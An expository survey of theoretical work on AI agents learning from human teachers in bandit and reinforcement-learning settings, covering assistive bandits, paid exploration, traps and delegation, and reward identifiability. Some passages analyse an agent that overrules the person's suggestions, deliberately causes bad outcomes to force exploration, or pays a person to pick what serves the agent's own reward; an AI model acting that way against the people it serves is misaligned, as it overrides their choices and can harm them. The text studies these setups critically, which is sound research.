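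Correct prior beliefs don't prevent the failure either. Suppose people know the distribution the two means were drawn from, and expect 0.6 from X and 0.5 from Y. They always pick the arm with the higher expected reward given the evidence so far. Let Z be X's expected reward minus Y's, given that evidence. Z starts at 0.1, and new evidence moves it up or down, but its average over all possible outcomes stays at 0.1. People try Y only once Z has fallen to zero or below. Since Z is never more than 1, its average can stay at 0.1 only if there is at least a 10% probability that people never try Y. In some of these cases Y is the better arm, so Bayesian regret is linear for a broad class of priors.

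A greedy teacher therefore breaks the no-regret assumption that lets an agent learn safely by copying her. Real people can do better or worse than this model predicts. A doctor who occasionally tries the other treatment out of curiosity, whatever its record, falls outside the model's permitted range and would eventually discover that A is better. But customers rarely see every earlier result, and a few optimists can't help people who never hear about their experiences.

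### An agent that can overrule the person

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, give the agent control over which arm to pull. Each round has three steps:

1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and their rewards.
2. The agent sees her suggestion, but no rewards, and pulls an arm of its choice.
3. The person sees which arm the agent pulled and what reward it gave.

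If the person knows which arm is best and only makes random slips, the agent can pull the arm she has suggested most often. Chan and colleagues prove that the agent's expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. If the rushed doctor suggests A for 73% of patients and B for 27%, and the gap in cure rates is 0.1, the limit is 0.1/(√0.73 − √0.27)², or about 0.9 lost cures in total.

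The same rule fails with a greedy person. Suppose a doctor knows that B cures 50% of patients but has no experience with A, which cures 70%. She suggests A for the first patient, and it fails. Her average for A is zero, so she suggests B for the second patient. The agent has now seen one suggestion of each and may pull either. If it pulls A and A fails again, she still suggests B for the third patient. B is then the most frequent suggestion, so the agent pulls it, and neither of them ever returns to A. However the agent breaks the tie, they get stuck on B with probability at least 9%, so the expected regret is at least about 0.018 cures for every later patient.

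To avoid this, the agent can explore on her behalf. Chan and colleagues' agent pulls every arm at scheduled times, which become less frequent but never stop, and otherwise pulls the arm she has suggested most often. The average regret per round goes to zero if she suggests the arm with the highest average reward more often than any other.

Their proof gives no finite-time rate, but a calculation shows how well such help can work. Suppose treatment A's cure rate is 0.2 higher than B's. The agent gives each treatment to 230 patients, then asks a greedy doctor for one suggestion and follows it for good. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that she suggests B is at most exp(−230 × 0.2²), or about 1 in 10,000. The expected regret over 10,000 patients is then at most about 46 cures. If she instead decided alone after one trial of each treatment, there would be a 15% chance that A failed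 and B succeeded, and she would never try A again. Her expected regret would be at least 300 cures. However, the agent's plan requires knowing that the gap is not much smaller than 0.2.

### How much the suggestions must reveal

Suppose each of K arms is equally likely to be the best, so that the agent starts with log₂K bits of uncertainty. After t suggestions, it pulls a wrong arm with probability f. Someone who knows which arm the agent pulled could then identify the best arm in two steps, by learning whether the agent was right and, if not, which of the other K − 1 arms is best. The first step takes h(f) bits on average, where h(f) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability f. The second takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits and is needed only with probability f. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most h(f) + f·log₂(K − 1), which is Fano's inequality. The information I that the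 suggestions carry about the best arm must make up the difference:

I ≥ log₂K − h(f) − f·log₂(K − 1).

Since h(f) is at most 1, Chan and colleagues simplify this to

I ≥ (1 − f)·log₂K − 1.

For logarithmic regret, f has to fall roughly as C/t, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T is about ln T. The requirement then becomes (1 − C/t)·log₂K − 1 bits, which approaches 3 bits for 16 arms as t grows.

With two arms, the simplified requirement is never positive, so it rules nothing out. It also approaches the same limit for any agent whose error probability goes to zero, so it can't distinguish logarithmic regret from slower learning. The version with h(f) is more useful. With two arms and an error probability of 1%, it requires the suggestions to carry at least 0.92 bits. For logarithmic regret, it requires the remaining uncertainty to shrink at least as fast as (log t)/t, up to a constant.

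The person's suggestions can't contain more information about the best arm than the outcomes she has seen. The agent therefore needs her to see enough outcomes from every arm and to make suggestions that reflect them. If the agent always pulls the arm it infers to be best, it tries the other arms too few times for her to learn enough about them, and her suggestions cannot correct it.

A person who chooses badly can still accurately convey what she observes. Under the win-stay-lose-shift rule, she repeats the last treatment if it worked and otherwise switches to another. If treatment A cures 70% of patients and treatment B cures 50%, she gives A to only 62.5% of patients, which loses 750 cures over 10,000 patients compared with always giving A. But the agent can infer from her suggestion whether the last treatment worked, so it can use any bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards, including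 one with logarithmic regret. This works only if rewards are 0 or 1, because her choice to stay or switch can distinguish only two outcomes.

### Which learners are easiest to help?

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas on simulated people who chose among four arms for 50 rounds, with each arm's success rate drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each learning rule, they trained a neural network to act as the agent. The table shows how much the agent's help changed the total reward, compared with the same person alone. The upper-credible-limit rule is a model of human choice that combines optimism with noise, and the Gittins index is a nearly optimal rule.

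| Person's learning rule | Agent knows the rule | Agent assumes the rule in the first row | Agent assumes she knows the best arm but slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

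Win-stay-lose-shift gained the most from the agent's help, which brought its regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the Gittins index achieved alone. The loss in the last row comes from imperfect training, since the agent could have matched the person by following every suggestion. An agent that mistook the person's learning for random errors made four of the five people worse off.

Across a larger set of rules, regret with help was lower when the first five suggestions carried more information about the best arm (correlation −0.82). Learners were easier to help when they followed a less random version of the same rule. A learner's suggestions already vary with the outcomes she sees, and random choices only make that pattern harder to read. This explains the apparent conflict with the finding that noisy teachers reveal more about the size of a gap.

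In another version, the agent could see the person's choice only by letting her pull an arm. The trained agent first tried the arms evenly so she could learn about them, then watched what she chose, and finally pulled the arm it judged best. An agent trained with a person who already knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

No people took part in these experiments, and 50 rounds are too few to test how regret grows. The agent's training also relied on an exact copy of the person's learning rule, except where Chan and colleagues deliberately gave it the wrong one. A real teacher may change her approach when the agent keeps overruling her, or may never see the results of the agent's choices, as can happen to a doctor whose patients go home after treatment.

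### Paying people to explore

*Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents* (Liu and Ratliff, 2025) studies the case where the agent can't pull the arms itself but can pay the person to try them. In economics, the payer is called the principal and the person is called the agent, but here "the agent" still means the machine. In each round, the agent offers a payment for each of K arms. The person picks the arm with the highest total of payment plus her own average reward so far. The agent sees her choice and receives a separate reward, but it doesn't see hers.

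To make her choose arm a, the agent has to pay slightly more than

(highest average among all arms) − (average of arm a).

If a doctor's average is 0 for A and 0.5 for B, the required payment is 0.5 cures. If A now succeeds, its average rises to 0.5 and the required payment falls to almost nothing. If A really cures 70% of patients and her average for B stays at 0.5, the agent pays an average total of about one cure before A's average first overtakes B's. Without the payments, she would lose about one cure for every five patients.

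The agent doesn't know her averages, so it has to find the right payment by trial and error. Liu and Ratliff's algorithm lowers an offer when she accepts it and raises it when she refuses, which takes at most about 2 log₂T rounds per search. But each new result changes her averages, and after n trials of an arm, one more can move its average by about 1/n. An arm that is bad for the agent may still look best to her, and then its average determines every payment. The algorithm therefore keeps paying for some trials of arms it has already rejected, so that her estimates of them become more stable. It also adds a safety margin to each payment.

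The agent's regret is how much less it earns, in reward minus payments, than a payer who knows her current averages and always offers the best minimum payment. As her estimates improve, the best arm for the agent to pay for becomes the one with the highest sum of the agent's mean reward and hers, which may not be the best arm for her. Suppose A is worth 0.7 to her and 0.2 to the agent, and B is worth 0.5 to her and 0.6 to the agent. The agent does best by paying her 0.2 to choose B. The bounds therefore measure how well the agent serves its own goals, and they show that it helps the person only if the two sets of rewards agree.

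When people always choose the option with the highest average reward so far, Liu and Ratliff's bound on the agent's regret is of order √(KT·log(KT)) for large T. No algorithm can achieve worst-case regret of lower order than √(KT), so even with greedy people the agent is within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. In Banihashem and colleagues' model, the same greedy behaviour gives the people themselves linear regret.

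Liu and Ratliff also allow the person to depart from her best-looking arm in round t with probability at most c√(log(2t)/t), where the agent knows the constant c. Any single refusal may then be a random departure, so the algorithm repeats each search and test several times and uses a larger safety margin. It must also pay for about T^(2/3) trials of each rejected arm, compared with √T before. The regret bound rises to order K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms. Liu and Ratliff leave open whether a better algorithm could close the gap to √(KT).

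Occasional exploration is easier to handle if the person otherwise picks the arm that is truly best for her, payments included. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, assume that the probability of her picking a different arm in round t is at most k√(log(2t)/t). With k = 1, that is at most 23% in round 100 and 3% in round 10,000. Their agent sometimes offers random payments and uses her responses to estimate the differences between her values, though, as with comparisons, it can't learn the values' absolute level. In the other rounds, it offers the estimated minimum payment plus a margin.

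This margin shrinks slightly more slowly than t^(−w/3), where w must be below 1/4, so at best it falls roughly as t^(−1/12). Summing it over T rounds gives a regret of about T^(11/12). Liu and Ratliff reduce the bound for a person who behaves this way to order √(KT), up to logarithms. The table compares the main terms over a million rounds, without constants, logarithms or the dependence on K.

| How the person chooses | Safety margin | Regret |
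|---|---|---|
| Follows her averages | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| Follows her averages, sometimes explores | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| Knows the true values, sometimes explores (Liu and Ratliff) | – | 1,000 |
| Knows the true values, sometimes explores (Dogan and colleagues) | 0.32 | 316,000 |

Dogan and colleagues show that their assumption doesn't require perfect knowledge from the start. Under their payments, a learner also satisfies it if she picks the option with the best average result so far and explores at a suitable declining rate, but a teacher who keeps a mistaken belief despite the payments does not. Liu and Ratliff's weaker assumption still requires the teacher to compute averages correctly and weigh every result equally.

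Both papers also assume that she responds honestly to each offer. A doctor who realised how the agent sets its payments could refuse A until the offer rose, even if she had no objection to it. The search would then find the payment she had decided to wait for, and the agent could no longer infer her averages from her choices. Some teachers may also refuse to trade patients' health for any amount of money, or may resent the offer.

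Whether the agent pulls arms itself or pays for them to be pulled, it deliberately causes some bad outcomes so that the person can learn from them. In these bandit models, a bad trial loses at most one round's reward plus the payment, and the next round starts afresh. If a trial can kill a patient or lead to another trap, forced exploration may do far more harm than the ignorance it was meant to reduce.

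## What if some mistakes are irreversible and the agent can ask for help?

Suppose an agent chooses a drug for a patient every day, and one of the available drugs would permanently destroy her liver. If the agent learns by trying every drug, it will do harm that no later choice can make up for. It has to learn about the danger before it acts, so it needs help from someone who already knows.

### Heaven or Hell

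*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". In the first round, the agent chooses between two actions. One leads to a state with high reward, say 1 per round, and the other to a state with low reward, say 0. The agent can never leave either state, and nothing it can observe beforehand shows which action leads to which state.

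Let p be the probability that the agent picks the first action. If that action leads to Heaven, the agent's expected regret over T rounds is (1 − p)(T − 1). If it leads to Hell, the expected regret is p(T − 1). These add up to T − 1, so whatever algorithm the agent uses, its expected regret is at least (T − 1)/2 in at least one environment. Unlike the agent in the two-clinics example, this one sees all its rewards, but the first informative reward arrives after the only choice that affects its regret.

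*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a trap as a state that makes regret grow at least linearly once the agent reaches it. Hutter (2005) had already given an example of linear regret caused by a trap, according to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which concludes that an agent can achieve sublinear regret only if it can recover from its mistakes.

Most regret bounds rule out traps by assuming that the agent is restarted or can get from any state to any other. Some papers compare the agent with the best policy from the state it is already in, so an agent that has entered Hell counts as perfect from then on. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for such guarantees eventually enter every trap they come across, because they never stop exploring. Another approach gives the agent a list of forbidden actions or a policy known to be safe, but someone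 has to write that knowledge down, which isn't necessary if the agent can ask a person for help.

### When only the teacher sees the reward

Kosoy's forum post *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward function. In each round, the agent can either act or delegate to a teacher, whom Kosoy calls the advisor, who knows both. When the agent delegates, the teacher acts in its place and the agent sees what she did. The agent never sees a reward.

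The teacher can make some mistakes. Roughly, she has to choose at least as reliably as a Boltzmann teacher with deliberateness β who compares actions by their long-run values, scaled so that the whole task is worth at most 1. The best action must therefore be her most likely one. β must also grow faster than T^(2/3), where T is the agent's planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ) for a discount factor γ.

Kosoy illustrates the condition with three actions, which here are three drugs. One does permanent damage and prevents any future reward, one does nothing, and one relieves the patient's symptoms for a day and earns a reward of 1. With a horizon of 1,000 days, T^(2/3) is 100. A teacher with β = 100 gives the harmful drug with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰, because that mistake loses the whole value of the task. Giving the inert drug loses only a thousandth of the value, so the teacher favors the effective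 drug over the inert one by odds of only e^0.1 to 1, or about 52.5% to 47.5%.

Suppose the agent knows that the three drugs have these three effects, but not which drug has which. It delegates to the teacher for on the order of T^(2/3) days, counts her choices, and gives the most frequent drug from then on. The teacher alone would earn little more than half the possible reward, since she often picks the inert drug. The agent's share of the possible reward approaches 100% as the horizon grows.

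The count is also why β must grow *faster* than T^(2/3). With a horizon of a million days and β equal to T^(2/3), or 10,000, the teacher picks the effective drug 50.25% of the time. After 10,000 delegations, the inert drug still has about a 31% chance of being ahead. If β is larger by a factor of ln T, she picks the effective drug 53.4% of the time, and that chance falls below one in a billion.

In this example, all the delegations come at the start because there is only one state besides the trap. In general, the agent delegates whenever every action has an expected loss above a threshold, given what it currently believes. A commenter on the post explained how Kosoy's threshold leads to the exponent 2/3. Let the threshold be T^(−1/x)/β. Two losses then depend on x:

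- When the agent acts alone, it loses at most about the threshold in each of about T rounds, which adds up to T^(1−1/x)/β.
- The agent delegates at most about T^(2/x) times, and each delegation loses about 1/β because the teacher makes mistakes. This adds up to T^(2/x)/β.

Raising x increases the first loss and reduces the second. The two losses grow at the same rate when x = 3, and each is then about T^(2/3)/β. They go to zero only if β grows faster than T^(2/3).

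These losses are shares of the total value. If β is proportional to T, the share is of order T^(−1/3), which amounts to T^(2/3) rounds of reward. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the same regret rate for the earlier setting. For a choice between safe drugs, a β proportional to T doesn't require the doctor to become more accurate as the horizon grows, because a single day's share of the total value shrinks as 1/T. The rushed doctor, who picks the better of two treatments 73% of the time whatever the horizon, therefore meets this condition. Only her mistakes about the trap have to become rarer as the horizon grows.

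Kosoy also allows for events that corrupt the teacher's advice, such as someone tampering with the channel to the agent or manipulating the teacher. The result still holds if the agent can avoid such events for a long time with little loss, and if the teacher avoids them as if the agent would act as badly as possible afterwards. Kosoy calls this second condition much too strong, since the agent may have learned enough by then to carry on without the teacher. A commenter found a gap in the definition of "avoidable", which includes even a brick that is certain to hit the agent in the second round, if it does no lasting damage. The first condition therefore restricts only events that do lasting harm.

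### Does a noisy teacher eventually enter the trap?

Another commenter, Tom, objected that the guarantee seemed impossible. A Boltzmann teacher gives every action some positive probability, including the one that leads to the trap. An agent that relies on her therefore has some chance of entering the trap, and a fixed probability of entering it makes expected regret linear.

Kosoy replied that the objection applies to a fixed policy evaluated over longer and longer periods. In the theorem, both the agent's policy and the teacher's depend on the horizon T. If the probability of entering the trap is p(T), the expected loss is about p(T) × T, which is sublinear if p(T) goes to zero. For example, a probability of 1/√T gives a regret of about √T.

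This answers the objection mathematically, but it requires the teacher to make fatal slips less often when the agent plans for longer. A person's error rate doesn't fall just because the agent has a longer horizon. Suppose the teacher fatally misreads a label once in a million times. With a horizon of a million days and 10,000 delegations, the chance of disaster from her slips would be 1%. With a horizon of a billion days, the agent would delegate about a million times, and the chance would be 63%.

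The rate e⁻¹⁰⁰ is much stricter than the drug example needs. If the teacher gives the harmful drug with probability q at each delegation, the risk over T^(2/3) delegations is at most q × T^(2/3), which vanishes as T grows if q falls faster than T^(−2/3). The stricter rate comes from the Boltzmann formula, which ties the rate of fatal mistakes to the rate of harmless ones. A pharmacist who checks every dangerous prescription twice would make fewer fatal mistakes without necessarily making fewer harmless ones.

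### When the teacher only has to avoid traps

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent sees the rewards as well, so the teacher no longer has to show which safe action is best. Kosoy requires two things of her in every state:

1. She never takes an action that lowers the reward the agent can earn in the long run.
2. She takes an optimal action with a probability above some ε.

Kosoy calls such a teacher ε-sane. She may give the inert drug 90% of the time and the effective one 10% of the time, as long as she never gives the harmful one. An agent that copied her most frequent choice would always give the inert drug.

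The 2019 version of the algorithm starts with a list of N hypotheses. Each one specifies how actions change the state and how the teacher chooses. The state determines the reward in a way the agent already knows. The algorithm divides time into blocks of m rounds and works as follows:

1. At the start of a block, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and looks up the best action under it.
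2. Before taking that action, it checks whether the teacher might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs with the new state and, if it delegated, with the teacher's choice.
4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

If the agent discards the drawn hypothesis partway through a block, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the check in step 2, or delegates if no action passes.

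The check works because the teacher never enters a trap. If the true hypothesis is on the list and every hypothesis gives her some chance of taking an action, that action is safe. The agent uses her willingness to take an action to judge whether it is safe, and learns from the rewards how good it is.

With three drugs, there are six hypotheses about which is effective, which is inert and which is harmful. Suppose the agent first draws a hypothesis in which drug A is effective. A is harmful under two of the others, and the teacher would never give a harmful drug, so the agent delegates to her. She gives C, and the patient's condition does not change. The agent now knows that C is inert, but either A or B could be harmful. It keeps delegating until she gives one of them, which must be the effective drug, and then it never needs her again. If she picks the effective drug 10% of the time, this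 takes ten delegations on average.

### Where the bound comes from

Kosoy bounds the agent's average loss per round, over all N hypotheses, by a constant times

ηN + τ/m + √(m·ln N/(ηT)) + (m·ln N/(η²T))·(1/ε + K).

K is the number of actions, and τ measures how much an error that isn't fatal can cost, in rounds of reward.

The first term is the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The agent discards at most N − 1 hypotheses, and each discard has probability at most η of removing the true one. The agent has to take this risk, because otherwise it would delegate whenever an action had even a tiny chance of being unsafe.

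The second term arises at the ends of blocks. Since all the agent's actions are safe, a block can leave it in an inconvenient state but not in a trap. The agent therefore loses at most about τ rounds of reward per block, and there are about T/m blocks within the horizon. Kosoy relates τ to the mixing time, the time the environment takes to settle into its long-run pattern under the optimal policy. If the distance from that pattern shrinks by a factor λ in every round, τ is at most of order 1/(1 − λ), plus the length of the longest repeating cycle.

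The third term covers blocks in which the agent drew a wrong hypothesis. If a wrong hypothesis leads to lower rewards, those rewards are evidence against it. As in Russo and Van Roy's analysis of Thompson sampling, the agent can't lose much without also learning a lot, and it has at most ln N of uncertainty to remove.

The last term accounts for the regret from delegating. The agent delegates only when it is unsure whether the teacher would ever take an action. This means that she takes it with probability above ε under hypotheses with a combined probability of at least η, and never takes it under others with a combined probability of at least η. Observing her choice therefore reduces the agent's uncertainty by order ηε on average, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε). The proof counts every block that contains a delegation as a complete loss. It also introduces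 another factor of 1/η because the agent may draw the true hypothesis with a probability of only η.

If η shrinks like T^(−1/4) and m grows like T^(1/4), all four terms shrink like T^(−1/4). For any single hypothesis on the list, the total regret is then at most a constant times

T^(3/4) · (N⁶·ln N·(1/ε + K)·(τ + 1))^(1/4).

The number of delegations grows like T^(1/4). Ignoring constants, that is about 32 delegations over a million rounds, compared with 10,000 for the agent that never sees rewards.

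The bound depends most on the number of hypotheses, N. Doubling N multiplies the bound by slightly more than 2.8, while multiplying τ or 1/ε by 16 at most doubles it. For the three drugs, N is 6, K is 3, ε is 0.1 and τ is 1. Even if the unknown constant is 1, the bound exceeds the largest possible reward until the horizon reaches about 2.2 million days, although the agent needed only ten delegations. With a hundred hypotheses, the horizon would have to be over a hundred trillion days.

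The bound is still informative about how regret grows, because an agent that always asked for help would not achieve it. For example, in a bandit with K arms, none of which is a trap, a teacher who picks arms at random is sane whenever ε is below 1/K. An agent that always delegated to her would have linear regret.

### Which mistakes may the teacher make?

The two delegative settings tolerate different teacher errors. When only the teacher sees the reward, she may be noisy, but she has to know which action is best. If she wrongly believes that the inert drug works, she gives it most often and the agent adopts it. When the agent sees the rewards, it will find the effective drug despite the teacher's false belief, provided she sometimes gives that drug.

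Some noise is therefore essential here. The inexperienced doctor who gave up on treatment A and never prescribes it fails the second condition, because her choices never show that A is safe. If she believed the same thing but accidentally prescribed A to one patient in a hundred, she would satisfy the condition with an ε just below 0.01.

However, the teacher's noise must never lead her into a trap. A Boltzmann teacher with any finite β might take any action, so she violates the first condition. The algorithm's safety check would also fail, because she might take any action under every hypothesis, and the agent would therefore regard all actions as safe and never delegate. Requiring the teacher's probability of taking an action to exceed some minimum might fix the check, but Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover that change.

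Limited exploration is also harder to tolerate near a trap, because nobody can learn about a trap by trying it and then carry on as before. The teacher has to know about it from other people's accidents, a textbook or general understanding. In the 2017 post, Kosoy calls the requirement unrealistic for humans because it assumes the teacher can already avoid any catastrophe.

*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has a separate result for a teacher who doesn't know the environment but has beliefs about it. If she chooses reliably according to her beliefs, and the agent assumes those beliefs are calibrated (things she considers 30% likely are true 30% of the time), then the agent's performance approaches the best possible *given what she believes*.

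The result applies to an inexperienced doctor only if she accounts for how little she has seen, so it does not cover one who saw drug A fail once and concluded that it never works. If cure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a drug that has failed once still cures a third of patients on average, and it has a 25% chance of curing more than half. A calibrated doctor with many patients ahead of her would therefore try A again.

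### Does the result cover environments with traps at all?

One of Kosoy's proofs assumes, without loss of generality, that the agent can reach every state from the starting state. A commenter on the 2017 post, michaelcohen, concluded from this that the result seemed to apply only to ergodic environments, in which every state stays reachable. Such environments contain no traps, so the theorem would have little point if he were right.

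The objection seems to confuse being reachable from the start with being reachable from every state. In Heaven or Hell, the agent can reach both final states from the start, but it can't get from Hell to Heaven. Removing states that the agent can never enter doesn't remove this trap. The assumption appears only in the part of the proof that deals with corrupt states. If every state stayed reachable, no action could lower long-run reward, so the first condition on the teacher would rule nothing out.

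He also questioned the post's remark that standard regret bounds apply only when the agent restarts. He was right about this, since others had proved bounds for environments without traps where the agent never restarts. The 2019 abstract more accurately describes earlier work as assuming either restarts or no traps.

### When no state ever recurs

Kosoy's algorithm needs a finite list of hypotheses and a finite number of states, but real patients are never in exactly the same state twice. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, each described by n numbers, and assume that the agent can apply what it learns in one state to similar states.

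In each round, their agent sees the state and decides whether to ask the teacher, whom they call the mentor, what she would do. The agent doesn't use rewards. Its regret is measured against the teacher acting alone for T rounds from the same starting state. That regret is T − 1 if she would reach Heaven and the agent ends up in Hell, and zero if both end up in Hell.

The transfer assumption, local generalization, applies when the agent is in state s but takes the action the teacher would take in another state s′. The next-state probabilities may then differ from those under the teacher's action in s by at most L times the distance between s and s′, where L is a constant. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably need the same treatment. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the state description must place the two spots far apart for the assumption to hold. Plaut and colleagues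 note that without this assumption, avoiding catastrophe is impossible even when the teacher's policy belongs to a fairly simple class.

The proof has three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one. For example, suppose the state is a single number between 0 and 1, L = 1, and there are 10,000 rounds. The agent has two actions and eight candidate policies, one of which is the teacher's.

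If the agent heard the teacher's answer after every round, it could follow the majority of the candidates that had been right so far. Each mistake would eliminate at least half of them, so it would make at most three mistakes. If it instead asks in only k of the T rounds on average and learns only from those, its expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times that bound, because the rounds are chosen at random. With k = 1,000, the bound is 30 mistakes.

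In the second problem, from the earlier paper *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), every action carries some chance of catastrophe, and the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the teacher. Thirty mistakes would be far too many if each could be fatal, so the agent must also limit how much risk each mistake adds. It takes its proposed action only if the teacher has already chosen that action in a state within a small distance of the current one. Otherwise it asks the teacher and does what she says. If that distance is 0.01, a wrong action adds at most 0.01 to the chance of catastrophe compared with the teacher's action, because she chose it in a nearly identical state. Thirty such mistakes add at most 0.3 to the total chance of catastrophe.

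**From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward.** The last reduction uses the same algorithm. Plaut and colleagues split the regret into the reward the agent loses by acting worse than the teacher would in the agent's own states, and the reward it loses because its states are worse than hers. The first part is at most 30 here, one for each mistake. The second part arises because the agent's actions have up to a 0.3 chance of diverting it from the path she would have taken. A diverted agent may lose every later reward, so this part is at most 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000. The total regret is at most about 3,030.

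A bound of 30% is weak, but it improves as the number of rounds, T, grows. Over 100 million rounds, the agent asks for help in a random 1% of rounds and makes at most 300 mistakes on average. The permitted distance falls to 0.0001, so the total added chance of catastrophe is at most 3%. The number of mistakes rises with T, but the risk added by each one falls faster, so the total risk shrinks.

The agent also becomes less dependent on the teacher. In the 10,000-round example, it asks roughly 1,000 questions at random, up to roughly 200 more because no earlier answer is close enough, and up to roughly 30 because its proposed action was wrong. DAgger also asks the teacher about states the agent reaches on its own, but only after the agent has acted in them, which is too late if the action led to a trap.

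### The cost of more dimensions

For states described by n numbers, Plaut and colleagues bound both the regret and the number of questions by order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),

up to logarithms. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so both are sublinear, but it approaches 1 quickly. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Numbers describing the state (n) | Exponent | Bound as a share of a million rounds | Rounds needed to reduce the share to 10% |
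|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.750 | 3.2% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.833 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.955 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.995 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs an earlier answer near every state it may reach. With points 0.01 apart, covering a unit line takes about 100 points, a square about 10,000, and a ten-dimensional cube about 10²⁰. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound by Ortner and Ryabko (2012), for infinitely many states without traps, has the same exponent, so traps are not the only reason for this growth with dimension. Plaut and colleagues also suggest that a set of stored demonstrations could spare the agent many of the questions.

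The agent must also judge perfectly how similar two states are, which amounts to always recognizing when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues call this a major open problem and say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

### Matching the teacher or surpassing her

Plaut and colleagues don't assume that the teacher is good, or even that she avoids traps. Their guarantee therefore holds even if she has explored little, but the agent learns her mistakes, so if she always gives the inert drug, the agent will too.

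Behavioural noise is a greater problem for this agent. The theorem assumes that the teacher follows a fixed rule, so that one candidate policy predicts all her answers. If she names the harmful drug once by mistake, the agent gives it. Even if the patient survives, the agent records that drug as acceptable in every similar state.

Local generalization also limits the ways the teacher can be wrong. Suppose she treats 3 mm spots correctly but has a dangerous misconception about 3.1 mm spots. Applying her answer for a 3.1 mm spot to a 3 mm spot would do great harm, even though the two states are almost the same. The theorem allows her to be wrong about both sizes, but not to switch abruptly from right to wrong between them.

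Kosoy's agent can surpass its teacher because it sees rewards and the teacher sometimes does the right thing. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. They also say that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the published formula depends instead on the number of hypotheses, which may be much larger.

If the teacher always gives the inert drug, Kosoy's agent does no better than the agent that copies her. It learns that C is inert, but A and B remain equally likely to be the harmful drug, so it delegates every day, waiting for her to choose one of them. No other algorithm could safely do better, because choosing between A and B without more information is the Heaven or Hell problem again.

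When one of the options the teacher has neglected may be a trap, the agent can't experiment to find out whether she neglected them out of ignorance or caution. Kosoy concludes that prior knowledge about the world limits the reward anyone can guarantee. To do better, the agent would need evidence about A and B from another source, such as another teacher's patients or a trial in which the damage is reversible.

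## Can the agent tell noise from ignorance, and what if it assumes wrongly?

The rushed doctor prescribes A to 73% of her patients and B to 27%. If the agent knows her β is 10, it can infer that she sees a gap of 0.1 between the treatments. Several of the methods so far need β in advance, but the agent can't infer it from her prescriptions alone.

### What choices in one situation reveal

For a Boltzmann teacher choosing between two treatments,

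log(p(A)/p(B)) = β × (m(A) − m(B)),

where m is the value she perceives. The left side is all that an agent can learn by watching her make this choice, and for the rushed doctor it is about 1. A β of 10 with a perceived gap of 0.1 fits, but so does a β of 2 with a gap of 0.5. More prescriptions measure the product more precisely but don't separate its factors. Adding other treatments doesn't help either, because doubling every value still has the same effect as doubling β.

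The agent also can't tell from her choices whether the perceived gap is correct, because that gap is the true gap plus her error. A doctor who correctly sees A as better by 0.1 behaves exactly like one who overrates A by 0.2 when B is better by 0.1.

Having several teachers doesn't automatically solve the problem. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) gives each demonstrator i a precision βᵢ and an error εᵢ in the perceived reward. The demonstrator's behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + εᵢ), where θ is the true reward, so adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from every εᵢ leaves all the behaviour unchanged. The true reward is only one of many that fit the data best, so the agent isn't guaranteed to find it.

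Their main algorithm penalizes large errors, so it attributes whatever the demonstrators have in common to the true reward. In gridworld simulations with five demonstrators, their approach earned 30.3% more reward on average than a method that treated all the data as coming from one expert. However, the simulated errors were independent and averaged zero. If all the doctors had learned the same mistake from one textbook, the algorithm would treat that mistake as part of the true reward.

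Longer tasks add another ambiguity, which remains even if the agent knows β and the teacher knows the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann teacher's policy determines the reward function only up to two kinds of change, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates the result. The first, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any route, these additions sum to an amount that depends only on the starting state. The second changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action but keeps their average the same. The agent therefore can't distinguish a treatment that earns 1 half the time from one that always earns 0.5. Confusing the two is harmless unless the agent moves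 to a clinic where the treatment works more often.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The agent's own rewards can help it tell noise from ignorance. Suppose it has found by experiment that treatments A, B and C have means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. A doctor who knows this and has a β of 10 prescribes them 71%, 26% and 4% of the time. The log odds are 1 for A against B and 3 for A against C. Dividing these by the differences in means, 0.1 and 0.3, gives a β of 10 for both pairs. If she prescribes B and C equally often, no positive β fits, and she must be misjudging at least one treatment. The agent no longer needs her advice on these three treatments, but it can use the estimated β to interpret her choices among others.

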